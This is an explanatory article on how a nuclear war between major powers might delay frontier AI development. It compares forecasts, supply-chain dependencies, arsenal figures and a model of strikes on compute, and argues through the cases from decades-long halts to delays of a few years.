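# AI development after a nuclear war between major powers

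## What AI development depends on and what a nuclear war would destroy

A nuclear war between major powers would strike many of the cities, industries and institutions that artificial intelligence (AI) development depends on. How far it would set AI back is an open question, with three broad views. The first is that progress would stop for decades, because the factories, wealth and trade behind it would take that long to rebuild. The second is that the delay would be a few years, because a good deal of hardware, knowledge and industry would survive and governments would badly want AI. The third is that AI development would recover with the rest of the economy if industrial society survived, and would end if industrial society collapsed.

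Almost nobody has directly studied how a nuclear war would affect AI development. In *Global Nuclear Effects*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) counted more than 30 studies of the economic effects of nuclear war from the 1950s to the 1980s and only a few since. Most of the older studies modeled all-out attacks on an economy with no internet and far fewer global supply chains. They rarely modeled small regional wars or the effects on countries that were not hit. Their estimates of how long the United States would take to recover range from a few years to several decades, and some researchers doubted that it would recover at all. None of these studies concerns AI development, so applying their findings to AI is an inference.

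*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), a forecasting essay by an AI product director and an OpenAI engineer, is one of the few direct treatments of the subject. It multiplies ten conditional probabilities to estimate the chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will exist by 2043. One of the ten is a 70 percent chance that war does not derail progress, meaning that it does not delay such AI past 2043. The remaining 30 percent covers every kind of war, including a conventional invasion of Taiwan, and does not indicate how long the delay would be.

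### What frontier AI needs

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date. Developers make these systems by passing huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve its outputs. Running the finished model requires only the weights and suitable software and hardware.

Training and running a model both require compute, the processing capacity supplied by AI chips, which are designed for parallel arithmetic. Nvidia remains a major supplier, and *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes how Google and Microsoft have expanded their own chip lines. In April 2026 Google introduced one chip for large-scale training and another for inference, when a trained model answers requests. Microsoft's Maia 200 is for inference only. So after a war, some of the surviving chips would be better suited to running old models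 than to training new ones.

Most companies that design AI chips leave the manufacturing to others. The most advanced chip factories, called fabs, are mainly in Taiwan, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's leading AI chips. South Korean firms supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Printing the finest patterns on chips requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Fabs also depend on numerous suppliers of chemicals, gases and spare parts, many of them Japanese.

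The finished chips go into data centers. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, wired together and cooled, and a steady supply of electricity that can reach hundreds of megawatts. Virginia is the largest data-center hub in the world, followed by Beijing and London, according to Stoutland and colleagues, but that ranking covers data centers of every kind, and AI companies have put some of their biggest sites elsewhere. Few people know how to run training at this scale, and they cluster around San Francisco, London, Beijing and a handful of other cities.

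All of this takes very large sums of money. In an informal tally published in November 2026 in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, Parekh (2026) put annualized revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, the two leading American developers. Their combined commitments to buy compute came to more than $1.6 trillion. A country short of food and fuel has no surplus on that scale to spend. The remaining input is trade. According to Stoutland and colleagues, roughly 70 percent of international trade now involves supply chains that cross several countries, and firms that receive parts only as they need them hold little stock against an interruption. An AI chip designed in California, printed in Taiwan on a Dutch machine and joined to Korean memory is an extreme example of such a supply chain.

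Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it almost certain that any transformative AI built by 2043 would still run on electric power, semiconductor transistors and chips from capital-intensive fabs. Their overall forecast is far more pessimistic about AI than many others, but this narrower claim matches the industry as of 2026.

Nearly every place in this account lies in a nuclear-armed state or in a country under American nuclear protection. The Netherlands hosts American nuclear weapons under NATO's sharing arrangements. Taiwan has no such formal guarantee, yet it is among the most likely causes of a war between the United States and China. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that if China invaded Taiwan, sanctions alone would shut down most of the world's AI chip production, even without a wider war.

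### How capable AI was in late 2026

The date of a war determines what there is to lose and what survivors could use. OpenAI launched its GPT-6.2 Astra model on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic claims that one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder, and that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (subordinate AI workers with their own tasks) for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and login screen, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

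*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an independent test of these two models and four others on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, which ran the test. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. However, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for the ability to speed up the development of new AI, the first of its public models to reach that level, according to InfoCity's Russian-language news report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If that rating is sound, the model, run from surviving copies of its weights, could do part of the engineering work of recovery, though people would still need to direct and check it.

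No developer is alone at the frontier of AI. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Shortly before their successors appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If one of the two companies were destroyed, the world would lose little AI capability. But both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a large attack on the United States could destroy both at once.

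### What nuclear weapons do

A nuclear weapon that explodes in the air over a city releases about half its energy as blast, about a third as heat and the rest as nuclear radiation. The blast, a wave of high pressure followed by violent wind, collapses buildings. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, so the destroyed area grows more slowly than the yield. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT. A 500-kiloton warhead releases about 33 times as much energy but flattens only about ten times the area.

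The heat sets fires well beyond the ruins, and in a dense city they can merge into one mass fire that burns nearly everything inside it. Fallout comes mainly from explosions at or near the ground, which draw up soil that falls downwind as radioactive dust. The dust decays quickly at first. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate drops tenfold for each sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of its level at one hour. Heavy fallout could keep staff out of an undamaged fab or data center for weeks or longer.

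Two other effects, electromagnetic pulse and soot, reach much farther. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of energy that can damage power grids and electronics. It spreads widest when a weapon explodes high above the atmosphere. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of the thin air below, and the moving electrons radiate the pulse over an area as large as a continent. Stoutland and colleagues found only a few studies of how such a pulse would affect a national economy. Burning cities produce soot, and any that rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, can block sunlight for years. The resulting global cooling is called nuclear winter, and scientists disagree about how severe it would be.

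The effects of nuclear weapons differ in reach, which is important for AI. Blast and fire destroy what stands within kilometers of a target, and fallout closes off land for hundreds of kilometers downwind. Electromagnetic pulse threatens the power supply of countries that may have lost few buildings, and soot threatens harvests even on continents where no weapon fell.

### Arsenals in 2026

Nine countries held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement.

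| Country | Deployed | In storage | Military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 |

"Deployed" warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all Russian or American. The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives the same totals, but it is not an independent check because largely the same analysts produced both sets of figures. It puts the historical peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. A large war today would therefore draw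 on a much smaller stock than Cold War planners had in mind, though still one of thousands.

The decline in the world's total number of nuclear warheads may be ending. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) attributes the decline to the dismantling of retired weapons, which is slowing while deployment of new ones speeds up. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. China's arsenal is growing the fastest, but even if it reached 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would be only about a quarter the size of the present Russian or American stockpile.

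### Three reference cases

The effects of a war on AI depend on its size, on its location and on the climate afterwards. Three cases cover the range.

**A limited exchange** is a nuclear war in which the combatants use at most a few dozen warheads and most of each country's industry stays intact. It might be fought between the United States and China in the western Pacific, or between Russia and NATO in eastern Europe. Where the war is fought matters more for AI development than how many warheads are used. A war around Taiwan could halt the supply of advanced chips while leaving American data centers untouched. A war in eastern Europe would spare the Asian chip factories but put the Dutch supplier of their machines at risk. Economists have modeled limited exchanges less than other kinds of nuclear war.

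In **a large exchange with little cooling**, hundreds or thousands of warheads hit the territory of major powers, including cities or industry, but the fires put too little soot into the stratosphere to ruin harvests. Only Russia and the United States could use thousands. The targets would be in North America, Russia and probably NATO Europe. The survival of most advanced chip production would depend on whether the war also reached China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Latin America, Africa, South Asia and much of Southeast Asia might not be hit. These regions would keep their farms and power plants but lose much of their trade.

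**A large exchange with severe nuclear winter** involves the same combatants and direct destruction. Years of cold and dim light then cut food production across the Northern Hemisphere and beyond, so countries outside the war also face famine. Even regions far from any target could collapse, meaning that industrial production and central government break down over a large area.

Some attacks fall between these cases. The US Office of Technology Assessment once modeled an attack with 100 warheads, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled one with 240 against the American energy industry. Those 240 warheads equal about 13 percent of the number Russia deploys today. The outcome of attacks this size depends heavily on what the warheads hit, because a country can lose most of an industry that is concentrated in a few places.

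### What counts as delay

Some Cold War researchers measured recovery by national product, others by industrial output or how well society functioned. Stoutland and colleagues point out that these differences make the results hard to compare. Claims about AI development after a nuclear war are also hard to compare unless they distinguish three events.

Running existing models is the easiest part of AI work to resume. It takes a copy of the weights, the software, some working AI chips, electricity and a small skilled staff. A country undamaged by the war might never stop running them.

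Training new models at the frontier scale of, say, 2023 or 2024 requires much more: thousands of chips in one network, reliable power for weeks or months, and engineers who have done such work before. Surviving chips could be enough, so a group might do this before any advanced fab reopens.

Building AI more capable than the best pre-war systems would be the hardest. It would require more compute than the leading developers had before the war, or methods good enough to make up for the shortfall. Chips fail with age, so developers would probably need new ones, which require fabs, their suppliers, trade and an economy rich enough to pay for them.

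In the strict sense, delay is the extra time the war adds before AI reaches a level that nobody had reached when the war began. Suppose developers regain the pre-war frontier S years after the war, and progress then runs at a fraction f of its peacetime pace. A level that would have arrived t years after the date of the war in peacetime now arrives after S + t/f years, a delay of S + t/f − t. If S is 5 years and f is one half, a level that was 4 years away arrives after 13 years, a delay of 9 years. The delay is longer for higher levels as long as the slower pace lasts.

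Estimating how long a war would delay AI requires a forecast of how AI would have developed in peacetime. The same war would cause a shorter delay if development was about to slow anyway, because of shortages of power or money or because governments intervened, and a longer one if it was about to speed up.

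## The view that AI progress would stop for decades

The argument that AI progress would stop for decades starts from the number of things AI development needs at the same time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed it in the most detail in their 2023 essay, but they expected a global nuclear war to delay transformative AI by "many years" and did not say decades.

### The Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate

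War could destroy data centers, power supplies, chip factories, or the specialized plants that supply those factories, and some of these plants are the only ones of their kind. It could also cut the shipping between them. Even if the buildings survived, demand for chips could collapse, and funding for new chip factories could disappear as a result. Armies could draft engineers, schools and companies could stop training new ones, and governments could divert the remaining chips to the war effort. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added that the threat of such disruption could be enough to scare off investors.

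They estimated a 7 percent chance that a nuclear war between great powers would delay transformative AI past 2043. They gave such a war a 10 percent chance of happening by then, and a 70 percent chance of being severe enough to cause the delay if it did. Nuclear war is the smaller part of the total risk from wars of every kind, which they put at 30 percent. That figure is roughly the product of a 40 percent chance of a severe war and a 75 percent chance that it would cause the delay. Most of the 40 percent comes from the risk of a war over Taiwan.

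All of these figures are judgments. The 10 percent is a compromise between forecasts of two different events, one broader and one narrower. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of a great-power war at roughly 20 to 45 percent, but that includes wars without nuclear weapons. A panel of about 30 experts and forecasters with strong records put the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2 percent, but that excludes smaller wars that could still delay AI. The 70 percent is not based on a calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed only a 25 percent chance of a serious delay if the fighting in Ukraine spread to NATO, because that war might stay limited.

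Other forecasters disagree just as widely about nuclear risk. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a newsletter post, compares two estimates on a question about escalation. The forecasting group Samotsvety said 18 percent, and Scoblic, a nuclear expert, said 65 percent. In a forum comment, Jhrosenberg describes nuclear war as close to a "definitional example" of uncertainty without past statistics.

The 70 percent is also not an estimate of how long a delay would last. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AI came by 2043 at all, it would probably come in the last five years before that date, so a delay of a few years could be enough to miss it. When they extended their forecast to 2100, they wrote that a war could stop AI development for decades and still leave time to finish by then. In their view, only a lasting inability to build such AI, or a lasting lack of interest in it,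 would matter. They still gave a 10 percent chance that some kind of war would derail it.

### The slowest-input argument

The general argument for a decades-long halt goes further than their essay and does not depend on its numbers. Frontier AI needs chips, electricity, skilled people, money and trade all at once, and a large nuclear exchange would damage every one of them. Some could recover only after others had, since a chip fab needs steady power and its suppliers need fuel and ports to make deliveries. Survivors would meanwhile put food, fuel and defense first. AI development would therefore resume only when the last of its inputs returned. If power came back in three years but advanced chips took 25, AI development would resume after 25 years.

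According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialized chemicals. Losing one input can halt production far down the chain even when everything else is available. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said in remarks quoted by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders that TSMC's fabs would stop working if Taiwan were invaded, because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. After a nuclear war, an intact fab could therefore stand idle for as long as its suppliers were in ruins.

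Most people who hold this view have stated it as opinion in online comments, without calculations. One commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, thought that a halt to trade between the United States and China, attacks on power grids and large-scale cyberwarfare would significantly delay AI in both countries even before a nuclear exchange. Another wrote that if advanced AI is as near as some people expect, a nuclear war could slow it down by "mere decades". The most extreme prediction came from a commenter in the debate over *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, an essay in which Macias (2023) argues that AI probably lowers the total risk to humanity because nuclear weapons already make that risk so high. The commenter predicted that no open society would survive a large nuclear war and that in 2,000 years humanity would again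 face the choice of whether to build advanced AI.

Only the widest wars would damage every input to AI development. If no weapon fell on East Asia, the argument that progress would stop for decades would depend on the loss of trade, and trade is easier to restore than a ruined industry.

### Whether AI needs the newest version of each input

A war that destroyed the most advanced fabs might leave older ones intact, and many chips already in use would survive. The slowest-input argument holds only if these could not replace the advanced fabs. Estimates of what the world would lose with Taiwan's chip industry alone, in a war without nuclear weapons, show how much depends on whether they could. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites one report in which other firms need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a prediction that world microprocessor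 production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 20-month estimate assumes that TSMC's rivals and their suppliers are still operating, which they might not be after a large nuclear exchange.

Old chips slow new research more than they limit the use of existing models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is about peacetime slowdowns, but its theory is some of the best support for the slowest-input argument. In this theory, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute. If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. By the same logic, if compute stopped growing after a war, progress would stop too, no matter how many researchers had survived.

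The paper's data, from two families of open models, support the link between training compute and time horizon, but they do not show what happens when the total stock of compute shrinks. The theory also assumes that AI systems could not keep improving AI software on a fixed number of chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. It calculates what share of a catalog of past innovations researchers could still have made under a cap on their hardware or on their total number of operations. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The caps that might slow it are 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. For a training run on tens of thousands of chips, that means hundreds or thousands of chips, and that many could well survive a war. However,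 the people who made these innovations had stable jobs, reliable power and colleagues elsewhere who could test the ideas at full scale.

Better algorithms could make up for lost compute, and a rough calculation shows how quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times per year, meaning that the compute needed for a given result falls by that factor annually. At this rate, a group with a tenth of the pre-war compute could match the old frontier in a little under two years. If algorithms improved at only a quarter of that rate after the war, the group would need about seven years, or about 15 with a hundredth of the compute. A shortage of chips could therefore cause a delay of more than a decade, but only if the shortage was extreme and research also slowed sharply. The calculation doesn't cover progress beyond the pre-war level.

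### Repairs in sequence or in parallel

The time needed to restore the inputs depends at least as much on the order of the repairs as on how long the slowest one takes. Repairs that all run at once take only as long as the longest of them, but if each must wait for the one before, the total is the sum of all their times.

Suppose that power takes 4 years to restore, transport and fuel take 3, the supply of chemicals and machine parts takes 6, and a fab takes 5. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give 4 years as the usual time to build a coal- or gas-fired power station in peacetime. The other numbers are invented. The table shows the total time for doing the work in three different orders, at peacetime speed and at half that speed.

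| Order of repairs | Years at peacetime speed | Years at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6 | 12 |
| Power and transport together, then suppliers and fab together | 10 | 20 |
| One after another | 18 | 36 |

With these numbers, a delay of two decades or more would require that the steps happen one after another and that the work be slow. A strict sequence is unlikely. Chemists could start once one region had power, before the whole national grid was rebuilt. Some industries depend on each other, as when power stations need electronic controls and chip factories need power. Survivors could get around this with stored or salvaged parts, since old chips can control a power station.

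Scarcity would slow recovery, because repairs that could otherwise be done at the same time need the same fuel, cranes and electricians. A country with only enough of these for one big project at a time would have to finish the projects one by one. The argument that AI progress would stop for decades is therefore stronger for a poor and isolated group of survivors than for a group of undamaged countries that still trade with each other.

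### What survivors would put first

Invention can stall for a generation without any physical destruction. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that US patent applications fell by more than 40 percent in the Great Depression and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. They also thought the mild recession of 1969 may have delayed travel to other planets by decades, because Congress cut the programs planned to follow Apollo. A society that had lost its cities would have far more urgent uses for its money than the United States had in either period.

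The patent figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure how often inventors file applications rather than what they achieve. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves noted that technology kept advancing in the 1930s. The Apollo example concerns a project that had little commercial or military value once the United States had reached the Moon.

AI has both kinds of value, so it is hard to rank it last among priorities led by food, fuel and defense. A government that feared a second war might count AI as part of its defense. One online commenter argued that, for this reason, the war could even speed AI up if many developed countries survived. AI would be most likely to rank last during a famine, when the people and fuel it needed would also be needed to produce and move food. Even then, a government might keep a few data centers running and delay building new fabs until conditions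 improved.

### Forecasts conditional on a nuclear war

Forecasts of AI dates that assume a nuclear war would be the obvious way to test the argument, but only Allyn-Feuer and Sanders appear to have published any. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasts usually leave out war without saying so, and calls for forecasts of how a war would change the dates.

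Metaculus users have mostly considered how AI would affect war, rather than how war would affect AI. On the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, 37 forecasters gave a 10 percent chance of a world war within five years of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. On a related question by will_aldred (2024), the forecast was a 30 percent chance that nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI. Neither forecast measures how long a war would delay AI. The *Appendix* to a 2022 series of research ideas on nuclear risk lists the effect of a nuclear conflict on international cooperation over AI as a subject for study, but does not estimate the size of that effect.

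### The 2043 forecast after three years of progress

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote. In 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030 at one point and October 2032 at another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a stricter definition of transformative AI, which must be cheap and widely used as well as capable. But if AI that met their definition also came in the early 2030s, a war would have to delay it by 10 to 12 years to push it past 2043. On their original timeline, a delay of five years or less was enough.

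Earlier arrival also leaves less time for a war to happen first. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over 20 years is about half a percent per year. Counting from late 2026, that adds up to about 2 percent by November 2030 and 3 percent by October 2032. Even if the 70 percent stayed the same, the 7 percent estimate would fall to about 2 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this and advised readers who expected transformative AI within 5 or 10 years to substantially lower their estimate of the odds of derailment.

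The risk of nuclear war may not stay constant over time, though. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a forum post, argues that the risk will rise as AI begins to improve very quickly, partly because this would upset the balance between states. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise expected that a country about to lose its economic and military standing to a rival's AI would be more inclined to attack. If they are right, a war is most likely to come late in the development of AI.

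The later a war happens, the less AI development is left for it to delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would take 1.5 years at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A war after the second kind of AI had been built could destroy those systems or prevent their use, but not delay their invention.

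A war would delay a given level of AI by many years even if that level was close when the war began. With 5 years of rebuilding and half-speed progress afterwards, a level that was 1.5 years away would arrive 6.5 years late, and one that was 4 years away would arrive 9 years late. The delay cannot be shorter than the rebuilding, so if the slowest input took 25 years to return, the delay would be at least 25 years. Progress since 2023 has therefore weakened the 7 percent estimate for 2043, but not the slowest-input argument, which depends on how long rebuilding takes.

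## The view that the delay would be a few years

The main reason to expect a delay of only a few years is that, if chip factories kept running after a war, new AI chips would soon outnumber those the war had destroyed. The most detailed calculation supporting this view is a 2026 computer model of military strikes on AI compute in the United States and China. In the model, even very large strikes delayed advanced AI by roughly one to five years. The model covers attacks on compute alone and leaves the rest of the economy intact, so applying it to a nuclear war is an inference, and a much safer one for a limited exchange than for a large one.

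### The debate behind the model

The model's author wanted to know whether states could stop each other from building very powerful AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the argument that prompted the question. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They argue that states would therefore stop each other by force, using cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers and their power supply. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

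Such a threat deters a government only if an attack would set its AI work back far enough to matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacks could slow AI but probably not stop it permanently. Algorithms and hardware would keep improving, and developers would get better at spreading one training run over many sites, so in time they could pass the current frontier without big data centers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that a state could eliminate a rival's AI program. The strike model estimates how long the slowdown would last.

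### How the model works

The calculation starts from a target in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A new algorithm that gets the same result from half as many operations doubles the effective compute of every chip that runs it. The targets come from two milestones of the AI Futures Project: AI that can do the work of the best human AI researchers, and ASI. The calculation assumes that an attacker wants to keep a country from training a model of the target size for as long as possible.

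The author then forecast how much physical compute the United States and China would have each year. They expected China's share of the world total to fall from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the date of the strikes, because the United States would close off some of China's legal imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips.

Algorithmic efficiency comes from a separate model of software progress. As in the theory of compute slowdowns described earlier, finding better algorithms takes compute to run experiments and, increasingly, to run the AI systems that design and carry them out. A loss of chips therefore lowers effective compute at once and slows later algorithmic progress, but it does not erase the algorithms that researchers have already found.

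Finally, the author reran the forecast with part of a country's compute removed. The delay is how much later the country reaches the target with the strikes than without them. The author varied the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hit chip production, whether the attacks continued, and whether the country pooled its remaining chips.

### Why new chips make up for lost ones

In the model, destroying 50 to 90 percent of existing compute barely changed the dates, because the stock of AI chips grows so fast that most of the chips a country will have in a few years have not been made yet.

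Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock triples every year. In peacetime it would have 300 units after one year and 900 after two. A war destroys 90 units, but the factories stay on schedule and add 200 units in the first year and 600 in the second. The country has 210 units after one year and 810 after two. It is still 90 units short, but the shortfall has shrunk from 90 percent of the peacetime stock to 30 percent after one year and 10 percent after two.

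The delay in years is ln(1 + d/L) / ln(g), where d is the share of compute destroyed, L is the target level as a multiple of the pre-war stock, and g is the yearly growth factor. The table gives the delay in months for a stock that triples yearly.

| Level of compute | Date in peacetime | Delay if half is lost | Delay if 90% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-war stock | At once | 4.4 months | 7.0 months |
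| 3 times pre-war stock | 1 year | 1.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 9 times pre-war stock | 2 years | 0.6 months | 1.0 month |
| 27 times pre-war stock | 3 years | 0.2 months | 0.4 months |

The tripling is illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on it. If the stock only doubled each year, a country that lost 90 percent would need 11 months to regain its old level, and it would still reach nine times that level less than two months late. In a slow recovery, the delay would instead be longer for higher levels.

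Counting chips somewhat understates the loss, because research also depends on the computing done in the meantime. In the tripling example, the country does about a quarter less computing over the first two years than it would have in peacetime. It reaches that two-year total a little over two months late, compared with one month when counting chips. That delay is still far too short to matter much if the factories do stay on schedule.

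### How much a tenfold loss would matter

A country might also stay short of chips for years. If algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5 times per year, as estimated earlier, and physical compute triples each year, effective compute grows about 10.5 times per year. A country that always had a tenth of its peacetime compute would then be about one year behind, provided that its algorithms improved as fast as before. They probably would not, because it would have fewer chips for experiments, so the gap would widen every year.

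Comparisons between the United States and China point to a similar figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and treats it as a lead of one to two years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely, for example by learning from the outputs of American models and copying proven methods. The article is about a deliberate slowdown, but part of its reasoning also applies to war. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect.

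For a country recovering from a nuclear war, the figure of 13 to 14 months is a better guide than six or seven months, because there might be no leader in AI left to follow. Even the longer figure is for a country at peace, with working industry and many researchers.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates the loss in capability instead of time. By its admittedly messy approximation, ten times more effective compute is worth about one standard deviation of human ability in a given field, roughly the difference between an average person and someone who does better than five people in six. This implies that, after a war, a group with a tenth of the effective compute could still train useful models, though they would be clearly weaker than the best pre-war ones.

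### When the war also stops chip production

The largest delay from attacking chip production was almost ten times the largest delay from attacking data centers alone. If the stock of chips triples every year, two thirds of the chips that will be in service in a year have yet to be made, as have nearly 99 percent of those that will be in service in four years. An attack on production would prevent most of these chips from being made, even if it left every data center intact.

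The delay depends heavily on when the attack happens. Stopping chip production causes the most delay early on, when a country still lacks most of the chips it needs to reach the target. When the country is close to the target, it has already installed most of them, so losing new supply makes little difference. Destroying existing compute as well as chip production did not increase the largest delay by much, but it remained effective for longer because a country that has lost its installed chips needs new ones again.

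The author also modeled an attacker that destroyed 90 percent of existing compute and then 90 percent of whatever the country added each month. This caused longer delays than a single round of strikes. Combatants in a nuclear war might not keep attacking for years, but lasting shortages of power, fuel and spare parts could have much the same effect by keeping new chips from running. The continued-attack scenario may therefore be a better guide to a large exchange than one strike followed by normal deliveries.

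In every scenario, an attack in the last year before ASI caused a delay of three years or less. This result assumes that AI will by then do much of the research itself and improve algorithms very quickly, even with fewer chips. If AI speeds up research less than that, the delay would be longer. The result also assumes that some chip production continues or resumes. If a war ended chip production, the delay would depend on how soon anyone could make advanced chips again.

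### Pooling the chips that survive

In peacetime, many companies share a country's compute, and much of it serves customers. After a war, a government could seize the surviving chips and give them to one project. In the model, the leading company receives 90 percent of the country's surviving compute and of all later additions, and uses all of it for AI research and development. Pooling compute this way nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and chip production. If the attacker hits only chip production, pooling can leave the leading company with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

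For example, suppose that the leading company has 20 percent of the national compute before the war and spends 37 percent of that on serving customers, the author's starting figure. The remaining compute, 12.6 percent of the national total, goes to research. If a war destroys 90 percent of the country's compute and the company receives nine tenths of what is left, it has 9 percent of the old total. If it uses all of that for research, its research project has lost less than 30 percent of its compute.

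Pooling would help most where compute is most scattered. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a forecast for 2026 and 2027, China has about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek has barely 1 percent. A national project that gathered two thirds of China's share would have about ten times as much as DeepSeek, so it could lose 90 percent of its chips and still have about as many as DeepSeek had before the war. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects China to centralize its compute even in peacetime so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match the American ones. If China does so before a war, it will gain less from pooling afterwards.

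One online commenter imagined a war in which the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea were lost and the leading American developer tripled its compute by merging with its rivals. In May 2030 the developer reached the level that the peacetime version of the scenario gives for October 2027, a delay of a little over two and a half years. The calculation is rough and based on one fictional timeline, but the delay falls within the model's range.

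A government can take control of scattered chips much faster than it can make them work as one system. Chips of different designs are hard to combine in one network, and moving them to one site requires transport, buildings and spare power. Pooling the chips also takes compute away from other users, who after a war might include hospitals, railways and the armed forces.

### Which assumptions hold in each kind of war

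The model estimates delays for a state that pays whatever it takes to keep to its original construction schedule. Like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the author expected attacks to scare off private investors. A government might replace their money if it considered AI important enough. It would need tax revenue or credit, construction crews and a power grid with spare capacity.

The 2026 war in Iran showed how a war without nuclear weapons can disrupt the chip supply. According to *West Asia war has exposed the fragility of our trillion-dollar AI investment*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Strikes in Qatar cut off a third of the world's supply of helium, which chip factories use for cooling. The war also closed the sea route for 70 percent of the energy that East Asian chipmakers import. Still, according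 to the column, there would be no helium crisis, because technology companies could outbid other buyers and find other suppliers. The United States, Russia and Qatar dominate helium supply, so a large nuclear exchange could cut off two of the three main sources.

The table compares the model's main assumptions with the three reference cases. The entries are judgments rather than results of the model.

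| Assumption | Limited exchange | Large exchange, little cooling | Large exchange, severe nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips arrive on schedule | Yes, unless the war disrupts East Asia | Unlikely, even if East Asia escapes attack | No |
| The rest of the economy works | Mostly | Only in countries that escaped attack, and with much less trade | In few countries, if any |
| The state can pay for the planned data centers | Probably | Not in the countries hit | Very unlikely while food is short |
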